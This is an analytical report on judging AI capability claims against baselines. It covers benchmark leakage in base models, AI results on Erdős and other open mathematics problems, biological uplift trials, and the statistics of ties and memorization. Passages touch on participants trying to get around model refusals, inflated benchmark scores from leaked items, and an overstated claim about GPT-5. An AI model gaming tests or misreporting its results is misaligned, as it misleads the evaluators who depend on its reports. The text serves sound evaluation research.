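*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also measured leaked questions in four base models, models that have had only their initial training. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. This method needs no access to the training data. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the answers. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it and the reference answer, apart from differences in capital letters and spacing. One model even reproduced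 a spelling mistake from the original.

They then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked item as wrong. They call the result the Anti-Hack score.

| Base model | Usual score | Anti-Hack score |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last when every leaked item is marked wrong, but this scoring assumes that the model could not have solved any of those items without the leak. On HumanEval, ERNIE's score drops from 100% to 3.66%, mainly because 96.3% of the items had leaked. It solved all the others. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, 85.4% of the items had leaked, and ERNIE was right on about 97% of the rest. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it was right on about 86% of the items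 that had not leaked and 92% of those that had.

ERNIE may therefore have been able to solve many of the leaked items anyway. The remaining items are not a clean test either, because the model may have trained on items it did not write out, or on reworded versions. Training on most of a benchmark may also have helped with the rest, as it did for Olmo 3 on MuSR.

The two scores are more useful as the ends of a range. If the method found every leaked item, and the leaks did not help with other items, each model's score without leaks would lie between its Anti-Hack score and its usual score. Hy3 would then rank above DeepSeek however much the leaks helped either model, because Hy3's Anti-Hack score of 78.55 is higher than DeepSeek's usual score of 77.95. ERNIE's range, from 68.55 to 85.17, contains the other three models' ranges, so it could be the best of the four or the worst.

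## The Erdős problems and the literature search

Unsolved problems look like an ideal test of whether a model can do more than look things up, because they have no answers that could leak into its training data. AI developers have often used the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996 and was famous for the number of questions he posed. The mathematician Thomas Bloom launched a website in 2023 that now lists more than 1,200 of them and marks each as open or solved.

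In October 2025, the OpenAI executive Kevin Weil posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". According to The Decoder, he also credited it with progress on eleven more. Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found the solutions in other people's papers. The post soon disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had amplified it apologized (Nusca 2025, *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*).

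GPT-5 had done a lookup baseline's job well. The mistake was to report its search result as a mathematical discovery. Bloom, who had missed these papers himself, called the literature search "already useful and impressive enough".

### What "open" means on the list

Bloom explained that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem. An AI system can therefore change a problem's status by finding a paper he missed, without doing any new mathematics.

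The label is stronger evidence that a problem is unsolved when more people have looked for a solution. If specialists have worked on a problem for decades, one of them would probably know of a published solution. For an obscure problem, the label may rest on one person's search of the internet. Such searches are hard because the answer can appear in a paper that never mentions Erdős. A passing remark in a 1981 paper answers problem 1089, and the paper's authors seem not to have noticed that they had solved an Erdős problem. An example that Marshall Hall published in 1947 disproves problem 707, which Erdős posed decades later.

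### Google DeepMind's test of 700 problems

Both cases come from *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026), the largest early study of the list. In December 2025, the team gave all 700 problems then marked open to Aletheia, a research agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini model. Aletheia checks its own answers, and it passed 212 as potentially correct. The team's mathematicians set aside 12 of these as ambiguous and graded the other 200.

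| Grade | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to the intended question | 50 | 25.0% |
| Correct answer to the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

The 50 answers in the middle row each solved a problem Erdős had not meant to ask, often a trivial one. Some entries on the site contained copying errors or left out a condition. More often, a technical term had two accepted meanings, and Aletheia used the wrong one because the researchers had not given it the site's definitions. For problem 75, the site had copied Erdős correctly, but he had misstated the problem in a 1995 paper. Aletheia correctly solved the misstated version, which was not trivial.

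The researchers then had to find out whether the 13 remaining answers were new. They sorted them into four categories.

| Category | What Aletheia did | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous resolution | Gave the first known solution | 2 |
| Partial AI solution | Gave the first known solution to one part of a problem with several parts | 3 |
| Independent rediscovery | Worked out a solution that people later found in the literature | 3 |
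| Literature identification | Reported that a published solution already existed | 5 |

Eight of the 13 answers were already in the literature, and five seemed to be new. The team had once counted nine as new, but that number fell as they searched further and consulted outside experts, who found earlier solutions and no mathematical errors. Feng and colleagues describe this last stage, checking the literature and the intended meaning of the problems, as the longest and hardest part of the project.

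Feng and colleagues regard five new solutions as an upper limit, because someone may yet find earlier solutions to these problems too. Other groups had announced AI solutions to problems 281, 333 and 1026 that turned out to repeat published work. Mathematicians rarely duplicate one another in this way. Feng and colleagues suggest that it happens so often here because the solutions are too simple to attract attention when a person finds them. Their experts thought that none of the five would justify a research paper by itself, and that some were at the level of exercises for graduate students. The solution to problem 1051 was the most interesting, and the team later generalized it into a paper with the help of AI.

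The researchers searched the literature thoroughly only for problems that Aletheia had already answered, so the results do not show that lookup would score 8 to Aletheia's 13. Published solutions may also exist for some of the other 687 problems, and a baseline that only searches for published answers would have earned credit for each one it found. Measuring that baseline would require running it on all 700 problems, and it could score higher than 13. Even then, the handful of problems with no published answer would be the evidence for mathematical ability, just as unfamiliar questions are in a test of question answering.

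### Rediscovery and recall

Feng and colleagues could not fully check whether the solutions they classed as independent rediscoveries were independent. They read the logs of Aletheia's reasoning to make sure that it had not taken the three solutions directly from a paper, but the logs would not reveal whether the underlying model had learned them in training. The researchers acknowledge that this may have happened and call the danger "subconscious plagiarism".

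Aletheia found a counterexample to Problem 397, and another group later found the same one with two other AI systems. The problem then turned out to be a variant of a question from China's 2012 team selection contest for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The question and its solution were on a public website, so any of these systems could have trained on them. The counterexample is simple enough that they could also have found it independently, and the final proof would look the same in either case.

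Access to the training data would only partly settle whether the model recalled the contest solution. Finding the solution there would show that recall was possible, but wouldn't prove it. If the solution were missing, the model could still have learned from a differently worded equivalent, the kind of soft contamination that researchers found in Olmo 3's training data. A proof checker wouldn't help either, because it tests only whether a proof is valid.

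Mathematicians can also already know a result that was not available to the model. Feng and colleagues think it highly plausible that people had already found the five apparently new solutions but never bothered to publish them. If so, Aletheia was not the first to find them, but it could not have copied solutions that nobody wrote down. A test of generalization depends only on whether the model had access to the answer, not on who found it first.

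### First Proof: solved but unpublished problems

The organizers of First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, ruled out lookup by choosing problems whose solutions had never appeared online. Each batch contains ten problems that arose in the contributors' own research and that they had already solved. OpenAI attempted the first batch and notes in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that at least a couple of the problems had been open for years before the contributors solved them.

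The organizers ran the second batch themselves on four AI systems, using models publicly available by 28 May 2026. Thirty experts refereed the 39 submissions as a journal would, without knowing which system had produced each proof. Tao (2026) reports in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* that seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade, meaning the proof was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

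A program that could only retrieve finished answers should score about zero on such a test, so seven out of ten is strong evidence that these systems do more than retrieve. The figure combines all four systems, though, and an individual system may have succeeded on fewer. Ten problems are also a small sample. If they were a random draw from problems of this kind, seven successes would be compatible with a true success rate from about 40% to 90%.

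The design still relies on people knowing the literature, as Bloom's list does. A contributor could have missed a published equivalent, but this is less likely when the contributor is an expert who has just spent time solving the problem. Using solved problems also makes failures informative. Since a short proof is known to exist, a system that can't find one has failed to do something a person has done.

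### FrontierMath Erdős: open problems with machine-checked proofs

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI that contains 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Bloom had previously criticized the use of his own list as a benchmark, because many of its problems were obscure and could be solved with slight changes to well-known methods. For this benchmark, he picked the most interesting and difficult of the 652 problems still open. A solution to any of them had to be good enough for a leading journal if a person had found it. Most had also received a lot of attention from mathematicians, so an old paper is much less likely to contain an overlooked solution.

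A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access but can search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier, so it can look up techniques but not finished solutions.

Epoch AI tested five models at launch. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. Two older OpenAI models and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable solved none. Although the difference is only two problems, further attempts suggest that it was not luck. GPT-6 Astra solved one of the two conjectures in all six attempts and the other in all four, each time for less than $300. A model with the same ability would have been unlikely to miss both.

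With larger budgets and repeated attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved three more. One was the first problem on Bloom's list. The problem dates from 1931, and Erdős called it perhaps his first serious problem. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. In the example, n is 4 and the largest number is half of 2⁴. Mathematicians had found sets where the fraction is about 0.22. GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as one likes.

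The five solutions cost more than $220,000 in total, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. All 172 extra attempts on 56 other conjectures failed. Announcing five solved problems without these figures would have given a very different impression from a score of 3%. Tao criticizes most evidence about AI and mathematics on these grounds, saying that companies announce successes but not failures, and often leave out the number of attempts, the computing cost and the amount of human help.

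The repeated attempts also provide a rough check on whether the model was recalling a stored proof. GPT-6 Astra's four proofs of problem 126 used three different arguments. The problem asks how many different primes must divide the sums of pairs from a set of n numbers. For the set 1, 2 and 4, the sums are 3, 5 and 6, and the primes are 2, 3 and 5. Erdős wanted a proof that the number of primes grows faster than the logarithm of n. The three arguments showed that it grows at least as fast as n to the power of 1/8, 1/3 and 1/2, respectively. A model reciting a stored proof would more likely have repeated one argument. But repeating an argument doesn't show that a model is reciting. GPT-6 Astra's two disproofs of the 1931 conjecture were essentially the same, even though nobody had published one for it to memorize.

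A score of 3% may understate the models' mathematical ability, because they also have to translate their proofs into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives an extreme example, an 18-page proof that took 1.2 million lines of Lean code because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet formalized. The benchmark is also so hard that four of the five models scored zero, which makes it impossible to rank those four by score.

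By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The count includes solutions by anyone at any cost, many of them from a large release of proofs by OpenAI, so it is not any one model's score. Among the models Epoch AI had tested by that date, the latest published training cutoff was June 2026, before the first solution. Future models may train on the solutions. If a model's training data includes all 17, only the other 51 problems would test more than lookup, and those will probably be harder on average than the original 68.

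Machine checking also does not fully settle whether a formal statement captures the intended problem. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an AI agent proved nine formal statements from a public collection of Erdős problems. The nine statements came from seven problems, only four of which had been unambiguously resolved. Some of the other statements covered just one part or variant of a problem. For the new benchmark, Bloom chose or reviewed the statements himself.

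### Famous problems that AI has solved

By the time Epoch AI launched its benchmark, AI had solved problems far better known than those in the DeepMind study. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had refuted Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős had posed it in 1946, and many mathematicians had published partial results. In July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. He had found it with Claude Fable 5.

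OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems in October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. By OpenAI's count, 63% of the 372 were full solutions, so the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it attempted. One result concerned the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how regularly the primes are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the zeros in a certain vertical strip lie on its center line. OpenAI's model proved that there are none in the outer eighth of the strip on either side, where mathematicians had previously ruled out only a narrowing sliver.

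On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, which independent mathematicians verified the next day with several proof checkers.

Retrieval of a finished answer can't explain these results. Generations of specialists had looked for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and could not have overlooked a published one. The evidence that the problem was open is therefore far stronger than it was for the ten problems of October 2025. How much credit the model deserves is a separate question. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge chose the direction of the search, moving from a simpler setting to one in which he hoped to combine two ideas. He says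 that Claude made an essential suggestion near the end.

### Novelty as a matter of degree

Even when a problem has no previously published solution, it can be unclear how much of an AI's proof is new. Tao lists "the degree of contamination of the problem with prior literature" among the facts that AI companies often fail to disclose. Adamczewski and Bloom interpret this as a spectrum. At one end, the model reproduces a solution from its training data. Towards the other, it applies or combines known results in ways that can count as real research.

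AI solutions to the Erdős problems vary in how closely they follow earlier work. Aletheia solved problem 652 by reducing it directly to published results. GPT-5.2 Pro's solutions to problems 205, 401, 728 and 729 closely followed earlier human arguments, according to Kevin Barreto, who helped obtain them. The unit distance result departed further from earlier work. Konstantin Kakaes writes in Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) that the model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem.

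Mathematicians disagreed more sharply about ten results that OpenAI announced in August 2026. One showed that not every group, a basic object in algebra, has a property called soficity. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that the key step combined ideas from two papers, from 2016 and 2019. The group theorist Francesco Fournier-Facio found the result less novel than it first appeared. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, called it "creative and at the same time elementary".

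Another of the ten results improved the best estimate of how tightly balls can be packed in very high dimensions. Stephen Miller complained that an argument presented as new in the proof came from a 2016 paper he had co-written. His complaint is mainly about credit. Adding the citation would not change the proof, but it would show readers how much of it was new. OpenAI said it would make small updates to the paper.

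An important result may also need few new ideas. The October paper on the zeta function does prove a new technical tool, but describes its own contribution as making two existing methods compatible, according to Leech and colleagues. GPT-6 Astra's proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture, open since 1962, is so short that its main steps fit in a paragraph. The conjecture says that a network of n points with more than (k − 2)n/2 links must contain every possible tree of k points, where a tree is a connected network without loops. The proof has three steps:

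1. Arrange the n points in every possible order, and in each order count the points that have a link to the first one. If the network has m links, the total is 2m(n − 1)!.
2. Show that, for any tree of k points that the network does not contain, this total is at most (k − 2)n!.
3. Combine the two, which gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2. A network with more links must therefore contain the tree.

The second step is the difficult one and needs a separate argument. Still, mathematicians had missed this proof for more than sixty years, so its brevity is poor evidence of how hard it was to find. Bloom's method of choosing problems helps in assessing difficulty, because he judged it before anyone knew the solutions.

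People also build proofs from existing parts. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer repeats the common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks and keep reusing them. He recognized one of his own tricks in OpenAI's October solutions to two very different problems, and called those solutions "deeply creative". It is therefore not enough to object that an AI proof recombines known techniques without comparing it with something simpler or with what people do.

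### Baselines for recombination

None of the tests described here included a baseline for recombination, but evaluators could build one from an older model whose training data ends before the solution was published. They would give the model the problem and the papers that the successful proof drew on, and see whether it could solve the problem. They would also need to test it with no papers, and with papers on the same topic that the proof did not use, since any extra material might help.

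Suppose a new model has solved 20 open problems. An older model solves 1 of them without papers, 2 with papers on the same topic, and 12 with the right papers. For about 10 problems, then, the older model could combine the ideas once it had them, so the new model's main advantage was finding them. The older model failed on the remaining 8 problems even with the right papers, which suggests that the new model's proofs of those contain a step the older model couldn't find.

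This baseline resembles the oracle nearest neighbour, because the evaluator picks the papers knowing the answer. A good score for the older model would not make the original discovery trivial, because the library in FrontierMath Erdős contains about 113 billion possible pairs of papers and choosing the right pair is a large part of the work. A bad score would be hard to interpret if the proof used ideas that appear in no particular paper, or if the older model made mistakes in long arguments.

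New proofs by people would be a better standard for judging novelty, just as new photographs show how close a new picture normally is to a training set. But nobody has a reliable measure of the distance between two proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom say that even deciding whether two proofs of the same theorem are different is subtle and subjective. Expert judgment is the best available substitute, and First Proof already has most of what this comparison needs. Its referees assess novelty as well as correctness, and its contributors have their own unpublished proofs of the same ten problems. The organizers could mix those proofs, unlabeled, with the AI submissions and compare the novelty grades.

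## Biological uplift trials with a search-engine control group

When GPT-5 found published solutions to Erdős problems, mathematicians objected that it had only searched the literature. In biological security, a good search can itself be dangerous if people could not have found the same information as easily without the model. Researchers study this with uplift trials, in which one group works with a search engine and another has the model as well. The first group is the retrieval baseline, and the model's uplift is how much more the second group can do.

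### Why a test score cannot measure uplift

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report released with the model, includes a virology test on which human experts averaged 22.1%. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had already scored higher. But the test compares a model with experts, and assessing safety requires comparing a person who has the model with a similar person who doesn't. A model with a high score may not provide uplift, because the internet may offer the same help or the person may not get good answers out of the model.

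*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an unreleased Amazon model helped people plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 69% of the AI-assisted chemical plans and 19% of the biological ones, but the model did not improve the plans in either field enough to meet the study's definition of material uplift. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that models working alone scored 0.605 out of 1 on a set of biology questions, while novices who could consult such models scored 0.422.

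### How the trials work

Researchers recruit people with a known level of training and assign them to the two groups, preferably at random, so that any differences in ability and background between the groups are due to chance. Participants write answers or plans, or carry out harmless laboratory tasks. Experts then grade the results without knowing who had the model.

Uplift can be expressed as a difference or a ratio. If the internet group averages 20% and the model group 30%, the uplift is 10 percentage points, or a ratio of 1.5. As with skill scores, the ratio depends heavily on how well the baseline does. A rise from 2% to 12% is also 10 points, but the ratio is 6.

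A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true effects that are reasonably compatible with the data. In a drug trial, researchers hope the interval excludes zero, which would show that the drug works. A developer who wants to show a model is safe needs the interval to exclude any effect large enough to be dangerous. A small trial can easily find no significant effect without ruling out a dangerous one.

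### The first trials in 2024

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Graders scored the accuracy of their written answers on a 10-point scale. GPT-4 raised the average score by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students.

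Neither difference was statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Such corrections set a stricter standard for each comparison because, when there are many, at least one is likely to look significant by chance. OpenAI notes that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if total accuracy had been the only measure. It also notes that these corrections guard against false alarms, while in a safety test a missed danger may do far more harm than a false alarm. With 25 people in each group, the trial could detect only very large effects.

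GPT-4 was already public, so no release depended on the result. OpenAI presented the trial as an early version of a "tripwire" for future models.

In the same month, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reported a trial by the research organization RAND. RAND randomly assigned eight teams to plan an attack with a language model and the internet, and four to plan one with the internet alone. Experts scored how feasible the plans were. According to Gupta and colleagues, the difference between the groups was far from statistically significant (p = 0.64).

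RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk", but with only four control teams, the study could have missed a change. Mouton and colleagues thought differences in the teams' skills and approaches probably affected the scores much more than access to a model did.

### Trials that informed safety decisions

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed such a trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic. It was part of the safety assessment of Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The models' safeguards were removed so that refusals would not hide what the models could do.

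| Group | Average score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 times was below the lower threshold, and every participant's plan contained critical failures. But Anthropic judged the result too close to the threshold to rule out the need for stricter protections, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It released Opus 4 with these protections, which Sonnet 4 did not need. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes Anthropic calling this step "precautionary and provisional". The trial was one of several reasons for the decision, along with automated tasks and tests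 by outside experts.

The caution was reasonable because the trial was small. If the ± figures are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for Opus 4's ratio is roughly 1.7 to 3.7, so the true value could have been above or below 2.8.

The upper threshold was badly chosen because a high control score could make it impossible to reach. The control group scored 25%, and as *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment* points out, five times that is 125%, so no model could have reached the threshold, however dangerous it was.

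Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes a later trial with PhD-level biologists. Those who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those who used the older Opus 4.6, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the card. Accounts of the trial differ on whether the internet-only group's average score was 0.27 or 0.37 out of 1, so the uplift compared with internet access alone is uncertain.

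Anthropic ran no uplift trial for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. According to the system card, the model was no more capable than the existing Mythos 5, so Anthropic used only automated tests. It gave Opus 5 the same level of ASL-3 protections as its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

Amazon's trial was much larger, with 527 participants, of whom 139 worked on biology. One group planned with a traditional search engine and another with the model. A third used the search engine on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second day. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if the improvement was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale, both for new plans and for revised ones.

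Only the radiological plans met this standard. Before wider release, Amazon trained the model not to give the kinds of help that had caused the uplift and updated its content filters. In a repeat test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. In biology, the model did not meet the standard for material uplift, but it exceeded two secondary thresholds, one for expert-level instruction and one for how often it gave technical instructions. Gupta and colleagues recommend safeguards and a repeat test before wide release in such cases too.

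"No material uplift" is a weaker finding than it sounds, because a model that greatly improved new plans but not revised ones would not meet the combined standard. The test of revised plans also lacked a control group, since nobody spent a second day revising with only the search engine. People usually improve a plan when they have another day, so some of any gain on the second day would have come from the extra time.

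### Written answers and laboratory work

The 2024 trials and those in the system cards graded what people wrote. A person with a good written plan may still lack the manual skill to carry it out, and two studies published in February 2026 suggest that the difference matters. Both used leading models from mid-2025.

Zhang and colleagues, who worked mainly at Scale AI and SecureBio, gave novices eight sets of written and computer-based tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without science backgrounds did the written tasks, sometimes with AI models and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47 people, who could program, each did the computer-based tasks under just one of those conditions.

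Access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper describes this as "4.16× more accurate", with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy was about 3.5 times as high. On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet, although the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question.

Only one set of tasks showed no uplift. The researchers had given all participants the main scientific paper they needed for it, and the internet group scored 0.582, compared with 0.534 for the group with models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that providing the paper turned a search problem into a reading problem. The control group had something like an oracle lookup, because someone who knew the answer had picked its source. If this explanation is right, much of the models' advantage on such tasks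 comes from finding the right material. But this is only one set of tasks, and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

In the laboratory, the effect was much smaller. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet alone or with models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked without guidance on five harmless tasks, three of which formed the core sequence, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers had registered their main measure in advance, and the people who assessed the results did not know who had used a model.

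| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Completed the task with the clearest difference | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (p = 0.059) |
| Estimate for a typical task | – | – | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

The main result, in the first row, is weak evidence either way, because its interval runs from a reduction of about three-quarters to an increase of more than two and a half times. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

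The last row comes from a statistical model that the researchers chose after seeing the data. It combines all five tasks and gives about an 86% probability of some benefit. People with AI models also had higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, even though the main measure did not detect one.

Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between high test scores and small gains in the laboratory. Novices may not recognize a wrong answer or know what to ask next, and a text conversation may be a poor way to learn manual skills. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the researchers warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

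Anthropic helped sponsor this trial after running its own laboratory pilot in 2024. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that the eight people in the pilot showed no sign of uplift, partly because even those with only the internet did surprisingly well. Another pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), compared ChatGPT o1 plus the internet with the internet alone and was also too small for a significant result. Anthropic kept its protections after the larger trial and applied them to Opus 5 five months after the trial was published.

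### Novices and experts

Most trials test novices, because the fear is that AI will give many more people abilities that only specialists have now. But experts may gain more from a model, since they can ask precise questions and catch its mistakes. In OpenAI's trial, the gain in accuracy was more than three times as large for experts as for students, but the comparison is unfair because the experts had a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions, while the students had the public version and spent time trying to get around its refusals.

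A trial with novices can't establish how much a model would help an expert. Experts start with higher scores, so the same gain in points is a smaller ratio to the control score, even though it may bring them closer to succeeding. A threshold stated only as a ratio could therefore miss gains among experts, who need the least help.

### A fixed baseline or a moving one

In 2023, internet searches mostly returned pages written by people. Search engines now put AI-generated answers above the links, so a control group with ordinary access to Google is also using a language model. Trial organizers have tried to keep AI out of the control group. OpenAI told its control group that using AI search features would disqualify them. Zhang and colleagues had participants search through Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI summaries, and Hong and colleagues blocked all known AI tools with firewalls.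 Even so, four of Hong's 76 control participants said they had occasionally used AI to study. Excluding these four did not change the conclusions.

These trials use a fixed baseline of what people could do before language models were widely available. Anthropic is the most explicit about this, measuring success against "tools available in 2023". With a moving baseline, the control group could instead use whatever is available at the time of the trial, including AI models already on the market.

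A fixed baseline captures the total change across model releases. Suppose 10% of people can complete a task with a search engine alone, and each of five successive models multiplies the success rate by 1.3. No release looks alarming compared with the model before it, but after five releases the rate is 37%. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4 warns of this "frog-boiling effect" when evaluators compare a model with its predecessor. A fixed baseline also prevents developers from making a new model look safer by first releasing a slightly weaker one.

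The argument for a moving baseline is that a developer controls only its own model. If people can already download a model that gives the same help, withholding a new one prevents little harm. With a fixed baseline, help that is available anyway would count against the new model. Amazon's definition of material uplift suggests a moving baseline, since it refers to what people can achieve with "other publicly available research or tools". Taken literally, that includes public chatbots, but Amazon's control group had only a traditional search engine. Anthropic also relied on a moving baseline when it decided not to run a trial for Opus 5, because it compared the model with Mythos 5.

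A trial with three groups could use both baselines to measure the effect of AI as a whole and how much the new model adds to existing tools. Suppose 20% of people succeed with a search engine, 45% with a search engine and existing AI tools, and 50% when they also have the new model. AI as a whole has raised the success rate by 30 points, which matters to governments deciding how much to spend on other defenses. The new model accounts for 5 of those points, which matters more to the developer deciding whether to release it.

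To have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller difference at the usual standard of significance, a trial would need almost 1,600 people in each group, compared with about 40 for the 30-point difference. No published trial described here comes close to 1,600. A developer that used a moving baseline with groups of the usual size would therefore probably find no significant uplift from a model like this one, or from any later model that added another 5 points.

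## What beating or losing to a baseline shows, and the rules that require one

A tie between an AI system and a naive baseline should be interpreted as cautiously as an uplift trial that finds no significant difference. The score is not evidence that the system can do anything the baseline can't, because a method without the claimed ability earned the same score. But the tie does not show that the system lacks the ability or that it works the same way as the baseline.

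### Ties

A score supports a claim of ability only to the extent that it would be more likely with the ability than without it. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a system can solve new problems. On a test of familiar questions, a system with that ability would score above 80% nine times in ten, and a system that only copies would do so eight times in ten. A score above 80% would raise the evaluator's estimate from 50% to only 53%. On a test of unfamiliar questions, a system with the ability might score above 80% six times in ten, and one without it might do so one time in twenty. The same score would raise the estimate to 92%.

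A tie with the baseline can also be evidence against an ability if a system with that ability would have scored clearly higher. If copying scores 50% and a capable system should score about 90%, a system that scores 50% probably lacks the ability or failed to use it. If copying scores 98%, a tie is almost no evidence either way. Evaluators can measure the gap between the baseline and a capable system with a positive control, as Mejia and colleagues did when they calibrated metrics for gene perturbations.

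Small tests produce ties easily. Suppose a model and a lookup each get 60% of 200 questions right. If the results are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +10 percentage points. An evaluator who wants to claim a tie should decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, then show that the whole interval falls within that limit. With a limit of 3 points in either direction, this would take more than 2,000 questions.

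Even a well-established tie does not show how the system works, because two methods can have the same average, or the same distribution of scores, as in the 3D reconstruction study, and still succeed on different items. Comparing individual answers is more informative. If a model and a lookup each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and their successes are unrelated, they will both be right on about 36. A larger overlap could mean that the model is copying, or only that some questions are easy for any method. Shared mistakes are better evidence, since a model that keeps giving the same odd wrong answers as the lookup is probably copying from the same examples.

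Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives a definition of memorization that tests for it directly. The evaluator trains a system many times with a particular example and many times without it, then compares how often it gets that example right:

memorization = (share correct with the example in training) − (share correct without it)

If the system is right about an example 95% of the time when trained with it and 30% when trained without it, the value is 0.65. Feldman counts an example as memorized when its value is above a fixed cutoff, such as 0.5. An example the system can predict from the rest of the data has a value near zero. The average over all examples equals, in expectation, the gap between accuracy on the training data and on new data. A system that is right on 100% of its training examples and 75% of new ones therefore has an average of about 0.25. Retraining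 a large model many times takes too much computation for routine use, so most evaluators have to rely on indirect evidence.

### Losing to an agent that does nothing

An AI agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that did nothing but return an empty response scored 38% on the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer service, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. In 38% of these tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the benchmark counts the task as a success if the agent leaves the database unchanged.

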